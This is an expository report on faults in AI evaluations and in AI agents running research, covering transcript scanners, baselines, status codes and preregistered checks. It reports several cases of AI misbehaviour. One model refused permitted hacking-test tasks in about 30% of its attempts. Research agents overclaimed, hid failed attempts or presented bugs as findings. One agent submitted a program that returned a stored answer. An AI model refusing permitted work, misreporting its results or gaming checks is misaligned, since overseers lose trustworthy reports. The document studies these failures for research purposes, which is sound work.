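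Sometimes fixing the pipeline shrinks a negative result without eliminating it. Munin had an optional step that moved frequently cited papers up the search results. This step appeared to make the search much worse, lowering its ranking score from 0.485 to 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1. A controlled comparison showed that the software was comparing scores calculated on different scales. With this fault corrected, the search scored 0.469 with the step, still slightly worse than without it (p = 0.014). The fault had exaggerated the loss more than twentyfold.

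In another test, the pipeline seemed sound. An early version of Munin's search model scored 0.479 on a public test, just below the team's passing threshold of 0.5. The team kept the threshold and ran BM25, an older keyword search method, through the same software. BM25 scored 0.652, close to its published score of 0.665, so the data and scoring were probably working. This check could not reveal a fault specific to the search model, but the team also tried that model's recommended input format, which raised its score only to 0.494.

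### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute found a different kind of fault by studying the transcripts of its hacking tests. Nine models from two unnamed developers each attempted 71 tasks ten times, for 6,390 attempts in all. In each task, an agent had to find a hidden string of text in a computer system and submit it. The headline score was the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts, so a task it never solved looked like one it could not do.

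That reading was wrong for a model labelled B4, because it had refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers. The software marked this as a wrong answer and prompted the model to continue, and the model refused again.

Staff first noticed the refusals while reading a sample of failed attempts. They then plotted the length of every transcript and saw that about 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had used the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or 85 per attempt. A keyword search also found refusals in 30% of its transcripts.

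The institute gives no corrected score and says only that B4 might have done much better. How much better depends on which attempts it refused. Suppose B4 would solve a hard task 10% of the time when it tries. Ten real attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, the chance falls to 52%. If it always refuses that task, the chance is zero. Some evidence suggests that the refusals clustered on particular tasks. B4 ran almost no commands on seven of ten tasks that no model solved.

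A pilot with one attempt per task would have caught this. At the same rate, B4 would have refused about 21 of 71 attempts, and an alert for repeated submissions would have flagged them without anyone reading a transcript.

The review also found that two of the reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set them to think at length. This amounts to a failed manipulation check. Three models tended to give up partway through and write long messages of resignation. The staff found very few malformed tool calls and no transcripts short enough to suggest broken grading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary, mentions refusals in 10% of attempts and policy warnings in 30%. Those figures match a different model, B5, so people who read only the summary would not learn about the worst case.

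### Three ways to score one benchmark

In 2023, visitors to Hugging Face's public leaderboard of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a surprisingly low score on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Its score of 48.8% was far below the figure Meta had published and below that of a smaller model, Falcon-40B. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains the discrepancy by comparing eight models' scores from three programs that were all supposed to measure MMLU performance.

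| Model | Leaderboard's program | Original MMLU program | Stanford's HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 48.8% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 52.7% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.2% | 35.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.3% | 26.2% | 25.6% |

The prompts differed slightly, and the scoring differed more. The original program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM has the model write an answer and checks whether it is the right letter. The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text.

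The leaderboard's program narrowed the differences between models. The gap between LLaMA-65B and GPT-NeoX-20B was 37 points with the original program and 16 with the leaderboard's. Someone using the leaderboard's program to study whether larger or better-trained models know more would have underestimated the effect by more than half.

A user in the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* blamed part of the problem on how the software split LLaMA's text into tokens, and reported that a later version of the program raised LLaMA-65B to 63.7%. Contributors to the program changed its scoring to match the original, and Hugging Face began recalculating the leaderboard. Each scoring method is defensible, so the error was comparing one program's score with a published score from another. Testing the new program on a model with a known score before the leaderboard opened would have exposed the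 mismatch. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) later published every prompt and prediction behind its scores, so outsiders can find the questions on which two programs differ.

### Baselines scored too low

A fault that lowers the control condition's score can make a useless treatment look effective. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers reporting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, improved mathematical reasoning, sometimes with rewards unrelated to the right answer. In one paper, random rewards raised a model's score on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for rewards based on correct answers.

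Chandak and colleagues compared each untrained model's reported score with its score in official releases or standardised tests, and found that most of the papers had reported baselines that were much too low. The likely causes include software that failed to extract correct answers, unsuitable prompts and limits on response length. In the random-reward experiment, the untrained model was reported to score about 49%, but it scored 64.3% in a standardised evaluation. Measured from the higher baseline, random rewards would add about 6 points and correct rewards about 13.

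Those reduced gains are rough estimates because they compare scores from two different pipelines, and a better pipeline might have raised the trained model's score as well. But one result from the original paper supports the criticism. Rewarding the model only for using the right answer format raised its score by 16.4 points, as one would expect if the untrained model had been losing marks for its format.

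The missing check was to test the model with the same well-tested software before and after training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) did this for a group of small open models. Reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant improvement to models already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning improved results more consistently.

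The same study found that scores can change substantially without any bug. One of its tests has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Scores varied widely when only the random seed changed, and running one model on five computing clusters moved its score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests. Even with that averaging, 30 problems are too few to detect a small benefit reliably.

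### A score of zero for o3-mini

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, reports a score of 0% on a test of whether models could do the work of the company's research engineers. The test asks an agent to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made. OpenAI uses such tests to judge whether a model could speed up AI research, so a score of zero is reassuring.

OpenAI suspected that the low score came from poor instruction-following and confusion about tools. The model often tried to use a command-line tool that did not exist, even though the prompts and error messages repeatedly told it to use Python. The resulting long conversations probably hurt its performance further. OpenAI gives no corrected score, but another result in the same document suggests that tools can matter a lot. On a public programming benchmark, o3-mini scored 39% with a standard set of tools and 61%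 with OpenAI's internal ones. The two versions of the model differed slightly, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

The zero is evidence that o3-mini was unreliable in that setup, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model could do if someone renamed one tool. OpenAI acknowledges this by describing its results as probable lower bounds. A short preliminary test, such as asking the agent to open a file and change one line, would have exposed the tool problem.

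### Log analysis

Researchers found several of these faults by looking at individual records, because a summary score had hidden the problem. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives a systematic procedure for this. The team includes staff from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and RAND. The paper's running example is a set of hacking tests on which models did unexpectedly badly.

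After deciding what they want to know and putting the logs in a searchable database, researchers read a sample of the transcripts themselves. A random sample shows what is typical, but faults are easier to find in attempts that were unusually long or short, ended at a resource limit, or failed on a task the model should have managed. In the example, researchers read a few low-scoring attempts and found that agents had called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

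Researchers can count faults only if they define them by signs that two readers would recognise. For a missing program, the sign might be the error message "command not found". Refusals are harder to define because a model can refuse at first and then comply. Dubois and colleagues used four categories, ranging from a real attempt at the task to a persistent refusal with no attempt.

**Building a scanner.** A scanner is software that searches every transcript for the fault. Simple scanners look for fixed phrases. In the example, a search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals worded differently, so the team switched to a scanner that uses a language model to classify each transcript. Some language-model scanners began doing the hacking task instead of grading it, and scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the messages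 that support its verdict.

Researchers have not settled how much text a scanner should read at once. The UK AI Security Institute got more reliable results in its earlier review by scanning one message at a time. Dubois and colleagues scanned whole transcripts because a single message cannot show whether a model that refused later complied.

To validate a scanner, researchers compare its labels with those that people give to a sample of transcripts. The sample should include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, so that researchers can see what it misses. In the example, the refusal scanner agreed with human labels 99% of the time across the four categories, although the description names two different models as the scanner. One of the researchers supplied the labels. The team then widened its definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that wrongly declared a task unsolvable,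 and checked the scanner again on the same labelled set. A new set would have been a better test, because the team had used the first one to improve the scanner.

**Estimating prevalence.** The share of transcripts that a scanner flags is not the share with the fault. If the scanner detects a share *s* of faulty runs and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound ones, and it flags a share *m* of all runs, the estimated prevalence is

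(*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a fault affects 1% of runs, and the scanner catches 90% of faulty runs but also flags 5% of sound ones. It will flag almost 6% of all runs, and only about 15% of those will be faulty.

Researchers can also estimate how many failed runs were faulty by reading a sample of the runs a scanner flagged and a sample of those it didn't. Suppose the scanner flags 100 of 1,000 failed runs, and readers find faults in 45 of 50 flagged runs and 2 of 100 unflagged runs. The estimate is 90% of 100 plus 2% of 900, or 108 faulty runs (10.8%). Dividing the 47 faulty runs by the 150 runs read would give 31%, which is too high because readers checked a larger share of the flagged runs. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs. Two faults in 100 are compatible with a rate from about 0.6% to 7%, or 5 to 63 runs, so reading more unflagged transcripts would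 improve the estimate most.

### Inspect Scout and broken environments

The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, open-source software for analyzing transcripts, on top of the institute's Inspect framework. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use missing tools. METR's *Running Scout Scans* documents a system for running such scanners on large numbers of transcripts, and its example settings include a scanner for broken test environments.

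A transcript scan that covers only completed runs can miss the most badly broken environments, which may produce no complete transcript at all. METR's example settings select only evaluations that finished successfully, and Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before searching for problems. Excluding these runs makes sense when studying an agent's behaviour, but a search for infrastructure faults should at least count them.

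METR's system guards against a different omission. If a researcher supplies a list of transcripts, the scan fails if it can't cover all of them. If Munin's logging software had similarly required a logged passage for every retrieval, the faulty comparison would have stopped instead of producing a number.

### Rerunning, excluding or counting as failures

Once researchers have found a fault, they have to decide what to do with the affected runs.

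| Situation | What to do | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer was wrong, but the responses are intact | Repair it and rescore every response in every condition | Removes the error without adding new chance variation |
| The fault spoiled the run itself, and the same model is still available | Repair it and rerun every affected attempt | Gives the planned estimate if the repair works |
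| Nobody can repeat the run | Exclude it, and report the best and worst cases | Unbiased only if the fault was equally likely to hit easy and hard tasks |
| The failure belongs to the system under test | Count it as a failure | Measures how well the whole system works, which may be far below what the model can do |

How researchers treat empty responses can reverse a conclusion. When Fischer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b five documents in its prompt, the model ended its turn without an answer on 162 of 199 questions, compared with 25 without documents. The table shows its accuracy under three ways of treating the empty responses.

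| Empty responses | With documents | Without documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 20 of 199 (10%) | 81 of 199 (41%) | −31 points |
| Excluded | 20 of 37 (54%) | 81 of 174 (47%) | +7.5 points |
| All assumed correct | 182 of 199 (91%) | 106 of 199 (53%) | +38 points |

The team counted the empty responses as wrong, which is right for a laboratory deciding whether to use this setup, but the resulting score does not show that the documents made the model worse at answering. With the empty responses excluded, the model did slightly better with the documents, but that difference is well within chance, and the 37 remaining questions may have been unusually easy. The result is inconclusive on whether the documents help this model. The two Qwen models gave no empty responses in the document condition and still scored 18 to 21 points lower with the documents, so the general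 finding does not depend on how empty responses are counted.

Excluding invalid tries can also inflate the score of a model that often fails to produce anything usable. On the programming benchmark in OpenAI's system card, the standard setup gives a model five tries at each task and averages its success over the tries that produced a valid, non-empty change to the code. A model with four invalid tries and one correct one scores 100% on that task, but would score 20% if invalid tries counted as failures. OpenAI limits the problem by marking a task as wrong if all five tries are invalid.

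Rerunning is usually the best option, but researchers must choose which attempts to rerun based on whether a fault affected them. If they give every failure a second try, a model that solves half its tasks will score about 75%. They should write down what counts as a fault and rerun every attempt affected by one, including successful attempts. Rerunning refusals needs extra care, because if researchers change the prompt to persuade the model to cooperate, they are testing what the model can do rather than what the released model does.

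Software can make these decisions easier by recording why it has no answer. When Munin's reading tool finds nothing, it reports whether it read the paper and the answer was absent, or whether it could not obtain the paper, read the file, identify the right paper or search the relevant part of the collection. Only the first is evidence that the paper lacks the answer. If the tool returned "not found" in all five cases, someone would have to rerun the searches to tell the real negatives from the faulty searches.

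## When AI agents run the experiments

An AI agent can take a research question, write the code, run it, read the output and choose the next experiment without a person checking each step. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 such runs by 18 models, lasting up to eight days, in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

No model can fit days of output in its context window, so long-running agents depend on written notes. Prime Intellect gave its agents a log file that a new agent could use to continue the work. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) have their agent reread its report, to-do list and code history at the start of every session. If an agent records a crash in those notes as "this method failed", later sessions will treat that as an established result.

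Suppose an agent tests 200 ideas, of which 20 work, and 15% of the runs crash. The other runs have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If the log records only success or failure, the agent will reject about 179 ideas, including six of the 20 good ones. About three of those six were rejected because their runs crashed, and the tests missed the others by chance. One in ten of the ideas whose runs crashed is good, compared with about one in 44 of the other rejects, so the crashed runs are the best place to look for lost ideas, but the agent can only find them if the log records which runs crashed.

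### Zeros with different causes

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 tasks based on published research to eight combinations of model and agent software, for 800 runs in all. Some runs received an automatic score and a code for the reason behind it. These five all scored zero:

| Subject of the run | Stored reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use of a small neural network | Judge unavailable | The grading model was down. |
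| Simulated molecular energies | No decision | The science was otherwise sound, but missing brackets made the results file unreadable. |
| Small farmers' access to markets | No decision | The agent wrote a hypothesis and stopped after about 65 seconds. |
| Teaching urban geography | No decision | The agent kept loading a large scanned document until the run crashed. |
| Predicting heart disease | Compared with the published measure | The agent never calculated the kind of result the task required. |

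Only the last zero came from grading the research itself. The code "no decision" covers three different events, only one of which produced usable scientific work.

A failed run can also be recorded as a success. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model on heart scans, then ended its turn, believing the software would wake it later. The system shut down before training finished, and the agent submitted no predictions. The stored status was still "success" because the process had exited cleanly.

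A hypothetical log entry for a crashed experiment might look like this:

```json
{"experiment": 17, "method": "new optimizer", "score": 0.0}
```

If a method scores 0.62 and 0.60 in two runs, and a third run fails but is recorded as 0, the method's average is 0.41. An agent comparing that average with a baseline of 0.55 would drop the method, even though it beat the baseline in both runs that worked.

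### How agents explain their failures

Zimmer and colleagues saw an agent run out of memory and conclude that its method "doesn't scale". When the agent investigated further, it found that its code was building a large matrix it did not need. After it replaced that step, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

Fei and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a task on restoring images. A strong existing model took 73 seconds to process one image and then hung, and the agent concluded that such models were too slow to be practical on its hardware. The real cause was leftover processes from jobs the agent had killed. The agent wrote this down at one point but still submitted a weaker model of its own.

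Bugs that produce a number are harder to notice. One agent studying batteries calculated that a common type of wear would be undetectable until it reached 122%, which is impossible. The agent presented this as a "critical finding" that contradicted the published paper. A tenfold error in units caused the result, and correcting it would lower the limit to about 12%.

An AI judge searched all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. Four of them bear on negative results:

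| Failure | Definition | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness | The agent identified a severe flaw in its work but did not fix it. | 660 (82.5%) |
| Overclaiming and selective narrative | The agent exaggerated its findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts. | 625 (78.1%) |
| Artifacts as insights | The agent presented a bug, an anomaly or noise as a discovery. | 419 (52.4%) |
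| Infrastructure error misdiagnosis | The agent blamed the method for a fault in the system, a file path or other software. | 51 (6.4%) |

Each percentage is the share of the 800 runs in which the judge found the failure at least once, and one run can appear in several rows. The 78.1% is therefore not the share of negative results that agents concealed. The judge found a misread infrastructure error in 6.4% of runs, but many runs may have had no infrastructure error, so the share of these errors that agents misread could be much higher.

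The judge may have flagged too many problems. It was instructed to find 25 to 40 distinct problems in a typical run, and software sent back reports that listed too few. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with them on 92% of individual labels, but Fei and colleagues do not break this figure down by type of failure. The missing breakdown matters most for rare types. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of runs for infrastructure misdiagnosis, for example, false alarms would make up nearly half of the 6.4% reported.

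### Unsound code and undersized runs

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rediscover the findings of 30 published papers on language models. The agents received each paper's question but not its method or conclusion. For every finding an agent missed, an AI model proposed a cause from a fixed list and the researchers checked it. The last column below applies this report's verdicts to some of those causes.

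| Category | Meaning | Verdict on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound implementation | The code has a serious fault, such as failing to extract answers, which can produce zero accuracy on every dataset. | Invalid |
| System errors | The run lacks access to something it needs, a model call fails or time runs out. | Invalid |
| Premature termination | The agent writes the code but never runs the experiment. | No result |
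| Laziness | The agent runs very few samples. | Inconclusive |
| Analysis failure | The agent runs the right experiment but misreads the data. | Valid data, wrong conclusion |

These categories count missed findings, so a bug that hides three findings counts three times. Most errors came from poor planning or faulty conclusions. The tests date mainly from August 2025 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

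Calling a small sample "laziness" can be unfair. One task allowed 300 calls to each model, and the agent had to cover three datasets with three rounds of answers. It could therefore use at most 33 questions per dataset, and one agent used 30. That agent's mistake was to report "modest gains" on one dataset when the number of correct answers had risen from 13 to 16.

Another agent tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. It wrote 500 prompts, covering 100 patients with five race labels each, but its software could parse only 182 of the answers. It found no significant differences and concluded that the model did not predict disproportionately high costs or long stays for any group. Comparing two labels for the same patient requires a readable answer for each. If the unreadable answers were distributed randomly, only about 13 of the 100 patients would have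 had both answers for any given pair of labels, so the result was inconclusive.

The agent listed the unreadable answers as a limitation. Wang and colleagues later used the agent's conclusion to check the software that splits findings into separate claims. The software and a human annotator each produced four claims, and neither list included the limitation. A log that stores only conclusions would also omit it.

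Results also varied greatly between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 out of 100 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is only possible if two runs scored 100 and one scored 0. Someone who saw only the failed run would have had a poor idea of what the agent could find.

### Giving up too early

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and six days to answer each. The agents started with ambitious hypotheses, rejected them after small tests, and presented these underpowered negative results as substantive findings.

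One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had raised the same objection in its final self-review, noting that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not rule out an advantage from such signals. It finished with 59% of its budget for model calls unspent.

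In the other run, the agent abandoned its planned main claim after an early test found no effect. It then used far more computing time to repeat a negative finding on models of several sizes, but those repeats could not make up for the weak test of the original idea.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to reach a more appealing conclusion. In a 100-task study by Fei and colleagues, a judge found overclaiming and selective narrative in 86 of 100 runs by the same model, Opus 4.8, but that label also covers exaggeration, so the two studies measured different things. In one flagged run, an agent claimed a "9.8× improvement" in an object detector whose accuracy score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15, which is still too low to be useful. The agent disclosed the low scores, so this was a misleading headline more than a hidden result. The agents in the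 Kirgis study also had days to revise their papers, while those in the Fei study had about four hours per task.

### What stronger agents already do

Some agents check surprising results without being specifically told to. Before its failed handover, the Sonnet 5 agent in the heart-scan task measured a training speed of 14.67 seconds per step. It recognised this as a one-off start-up delay, measured again and got 0.10 seconds. It then timed the whole process on real data and settled on 0.22 seconds. The agent in the image task faced a similar delay but attributed it to the model.

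In the study of unpublished papers, a repeat of the data-shift experiment seemed to reverse the negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Agents can also catch faults that people miss. An agent called Station discovered that the compiled code in a speed-training contest had been silently ignoring one of its settings for months. An experiment that varied this setting would have shown no effect, however important the setting was.

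Better debugging does not seem to guarantee more candid reports. Fei and colleagues' judge found infrastructure misdiagnosis in 2 of 100 runs by Opus 4.8 and 13 of 100 by the much weaker GPT-5-mini, though the two ran in different agent software. The judge found overclaiming in 86 of the Opus runs and 69 of the GPT-5-mini runs.

Newer models may also be reporting their results more honestly. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A submission passed the integrity check only if it met every condition, such as reporting numbers that match its logs. Of 135 submissions, 114 failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. The check covers honest reporting in general,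 so an agent could pass it and still abandon a good idea after a weak test.

### Better records and checks

**Separate status codes.** A more useful version of the earlier log entry would be:

```json
{
  "experiment": 17,
  "method": "new optimizer",
  "status": "crash",
  "score": null,
  "cause": "out of memory while building a matrix",
  "control_passed": null,
  "interval": null,
  "next_step": "repair and rerun"
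}
```

In this format, `null` means that no value exists. The other status codes would be "invalid", "inconclusive", "informative_null" and "effect_detected", and only "informative_null" would let an agent drop an idea as tested. Software should set the status wherever it can, since an agent that misreads a crash will also mislabel it. Reports should leave missing scores out of averages but show the number of crashes beside each average, because a method that crashes constantly has a problem.

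Fei and colleagues already use reason codes to stop their judge from treating every zero as bad research, but giving such codes to the agents themselves is only a proposal. Zimmer and colleagues require their agent to record failures, but the format for its code history ends with a metric and its value, which a crashed run does not have.

Zimmer and colleagues tell their agent to treat a crash as a bug, not as evidence that the idea is bad. After an out-of-memory error, the agent must try several ways of saving memory before reporting that a method does not scale. It may use small trial runs to find bugs but not to judge ideas. Each rule responds to a failure the team saw. The memory case shows that a repair can rescue a good method, but we can't tell from one case how often the rule helps.

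Prime Intellect's contest requires results to clear a statistical noise floor, so that nobody wins with a lucky random seed. Rejected ideas need the same protection from noise, though extending the noise floor to them is still a proposal. Suppose repeated runs of the baseline vary with a standard deviation of 15 steps. Comparing one run of a new method with one run of the baseline then has a 95% margin of error of about 42 steps, which is too wide to reliably detect a true saving of 20 steps. Detecting that saving with 80% power takes about nine runs of each version. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists a best result of 2,726 steps, so 20 steps would be less than 1%, but an agent can accumulate many such gains.

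One of Fei and colleagues' agents reported that a simple model predicted a building's energy load 22.4% better than a neural network. The network had barely learned anything, explaining about 8% of the variation when the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. A required positive control, in which the network must reach its usual performance before any comparison, would have blocked this result. It would also stop a broken setup from producing a false null.

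The positive control should run where the agent can't tamper with it. One agent submitted a program that returned a stored answer unless someone switched on the real search, and an agent that does this could also fake a control. Drug trials have long used positive controls, but requiring them for research agents is still a proposal.

Some indirect evidence supports giving discarded ideas a second reviewer. Fei and colleagues compared two AI judges on the 50 runs that experts had labelled. The judge that could open the code, data and logs found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, while the one that read only the transcript in a single pass found 64%. The first judge also had more detailed instructions, so file access may not explain the whole difference.

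In the study of unpublished papers, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Reviewers would therefore need the power to change ideas from "rejected" to "untested" and put them back in the queue, starting with those whose experiments crashed.

Researchers could test these remedies by giving agents ideas that are known to work and planting bugs that make some of those ideas crash or appear useless. They would randomly give some agents an ordinary log and others the status codes, controls or reviewer, then count how many of the working ideas each group abandoned.

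## Fixing the rules in advance and checking welcome results as hard as unwelcome ones

A researcher who dislikes a null result can always say that the run was broken. Most pipelines have some flaw that a researcher will find by looking hard enough, so they can keep a favourite hypothesis however many tests it fails. This is the strongest objection to the checks described so far, because each one gives researchers another reason to discard a result.

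### The experimenter's regress

In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space from violent events such as colliding stars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were not good enough.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began fieldwork among these physicists in 1972, called their problem the experimenter's regress. They judge whether a detector works by whether it gives the right result, but they disagree about what the right result is. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, writes that the argument about whose experiments were good "can go on for ever". Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*, describes the view as a circle in which a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good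 apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

Physicists can address the experimenter's regress by calibrating the instrument, which means feeding it a signal of known size and seeing whether it registers. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes Franklin's argument that this lets them validate an instrument without relying on their interpretation of the disputed result. Collins replies that calibration is not enough, and that an agreement from outside the experiment ends the argument.

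Weber's case partly supports Collins. Physicists calibrated the bars with electrical pulses, and according to a chapter summary on Cardiff University's website, Weber could have defended his claim longer by rejecting this test. An electrical pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave, so someone who expects real waves to behave differently can reject the calibration.

Planted lies and purpose-trained models are the machine-learning equivalent of those pulses, and they avoid the regress to different degrees. The regress is easy to avoid for ordinary software faults. Collins's argument depends on experiments requiring skills that nobody can fully write down, but a language-model experiment can store every prompt, response and line of code. Munin's log was missing passages that the model had read, which would have been a fault whichever system had scored higher.

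The regress remains when people can dispute whether the control is a fair substitute for the real thing. Suppose a copy of Llama trained to report injected concepts passed the introspection test and the original Llama failed. A defender of introspection could say that natural introspection is subtler than the trained kind. Someone who suspects a model of hiding sabotage could likewise say that its sabotage is subtler than that of any model researchers trained to sabotage. The two sides can limit this argument by agreeing before the run on which control would convince them that the test works.

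Measuring the same thing in a different way also helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* discusses Ian Hacking's argument that two very different instruments are unlikely to produce the same false pattern, because their errors have different sources. It adds that this doesn't help when only one kind of instrument exists. That is nearly the case for tests for hidden sabotage.

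### Debugging only disappointing results

Researchers must decide whether to accept a result as significant or inspect the equipment further, which *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* counts as one of the crucial decisions in research. If they inspect only when they dislike the result, they will bias their findings even if every repair is correct.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 training methods, none of which has any effect. Ten of the experiments have faults that make the method look 10 points better than it is, and another ten have faults that make it look 10 points worse. Ignoring chance variation, the average measured benefit is zero. The team then looks for bugs in every experiment that showed no benefit. It repairs the ten faults that made methods look worse, but doesn't check the ten experiments that seemed to succeed. Half as many results are now wrong, but the average measured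 benefit has risen to 1 point because all the remaining errors make methods look better than they are.

In a safety evaluation, the bias can be in the opposite direction. A developer who investigates only alarming results will fix faults that exaggerate danger but miss those that hide it.

Repeating the run after each repair adds a second bias, because every new run is another chance to get the desired answer. If a team responds to each disappointing result by fixing a harmless flaw and rerunning, up to three times, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 19%. A developer who reruns only alarms is more likely to miss a real danger, because a test with 80% power will detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time, and three times in a row only 51% of the time.

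*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) gives an unusually open account of repeated checking. After the team fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions, an automatic safety classifier flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%. One author read some of the answers without being told which model had written them, and detected no rise. The team then registered another reading on new prompts, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Later, three outside readers all detected a rise, about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's.

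The outside readers' judgments are probably better evidence than the author's, because the author knew which result the team expected. But the team might not have recruited outside readers if the author's first reading had agreed with the classifier. The paper reports every reading in order and labels the outside ones exploratory, so its audience can take that possibility into account.

### Gates that ignore the result

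The team should decide what counts as a fault before the run, when nobody knows the result. The checks a run must pass should apply to every condition and every outcome, and they should not use the difference between conditions.

Software can hide the result while the team checks the run. In Panossian's study of how the format of a theory affects the programs that models write from it, the software calculated every score under neutral labels and stored a fingerprint of the scores before attaching the real labels. Gates can still have a separate limit for each condition, which the team sees only as "A" or "B".

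Repairs should also cover every condition, and the team should publish the new results even if a success disappears.

Nikkumbh and colleagues wanted to know whether keeping certain layers of a model at higher precision protects its safety when the rest is compressed. The test made sense only if ordinary compression made the model less safe, so they registered that as a requirement before running any compressed model. Ordinary compression caused no detectable rise in flagged answers (+0.2 points, interval −1.2 to +1.5), so they reported the safety hypothesis as untested.

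The version that was supposed to be safer produced more flagged answers than ordinary compression, 10.0% compared with 7.0%. If the team had announced the gate after seeing those numbers, the verdict of "untested" would have looked like an excuse. The verdict is credible because the gate came first, and the team still published the numbers.

No list of gates will cover every fault, so a team can also schedule a fixed amount of checking whatever the result. For example, someone who does not know the result could read 50 random transcripts from each condition. If the team finds a fault after seeing the result, it should prove the fault from the records, look for it in every condition, and publish the results from before and after the repair.

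### A significant result that disappeared

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) describes a fault that produced the result Otterson had predicted. A "Tester" model wrote tests for a program. Software then inserted small defects into the program to find ones the tests missed, and a "Critic" model wrote new tests to catch those. Otterson had preregistered the prediction that a Critic from a different company would catch more of the missed defects than one from the Tester's own company.

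In the first analysis, the other company's Critic caught 217 defects that the same-company Critic missed, and the same-company Critic caught none that the other missed. The p-value was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, the probability that 217 coin tosses all land the same way.

The same-company Critic wrote much longer replies. The software silently cut them off at 16,000 tokens, rejected the incomplete files, and gave the Critic no credit for them. Nothing crashed, so the automatic checks missed the fault. An adversarial review of the finished analysis found it by examining why those replies kept failing.

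After the repair, the count was 5 to 0 and the p-value was 0.0625. Otterson acknowledges that this result is inconclusive, and it does not show that the two Critics are equally good. Of the original 217 defects, 32 came from a program on which the repaired comparison found no difference. The other 185 came from a program that dropped out of the comparison because the same-company Critic never completed a valid run on it. On three of the four remaining programs, both Critics caught nearly everything, which left little room for a difference.

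The same repair strengthened the study's other main result. Before the repair, 79 defects were caught only with the same-company Critic's help and 5 only without it. Afterwards, the counts were 105 and 0. A repair that applies to the whole experiment is easier to trust because it can strengthen the evidence for one hypothesis and weaken the evidence for another.

The program that dropped out had failed four times. Before the fifth attempt, Otterson wrote in the study's log that if it failed too, the attempts would end and the result would count as missing. It failed, and Otterson followed the rule. Without that rule, the team could have kept trying until a run finished, and nobody could have told whether it stopped because the run was valid or because it liked the result.

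A second experiment had such rules from the start. Every Critic began with the same tests, which removed a source of chance variation. The software never repeated a valid run, and it repeated a crashed one only once. If the starting measurement could not be reproduced, the software discarded the results for every condition that shared that starting point. It applied the crash rule and the discard rule once each.

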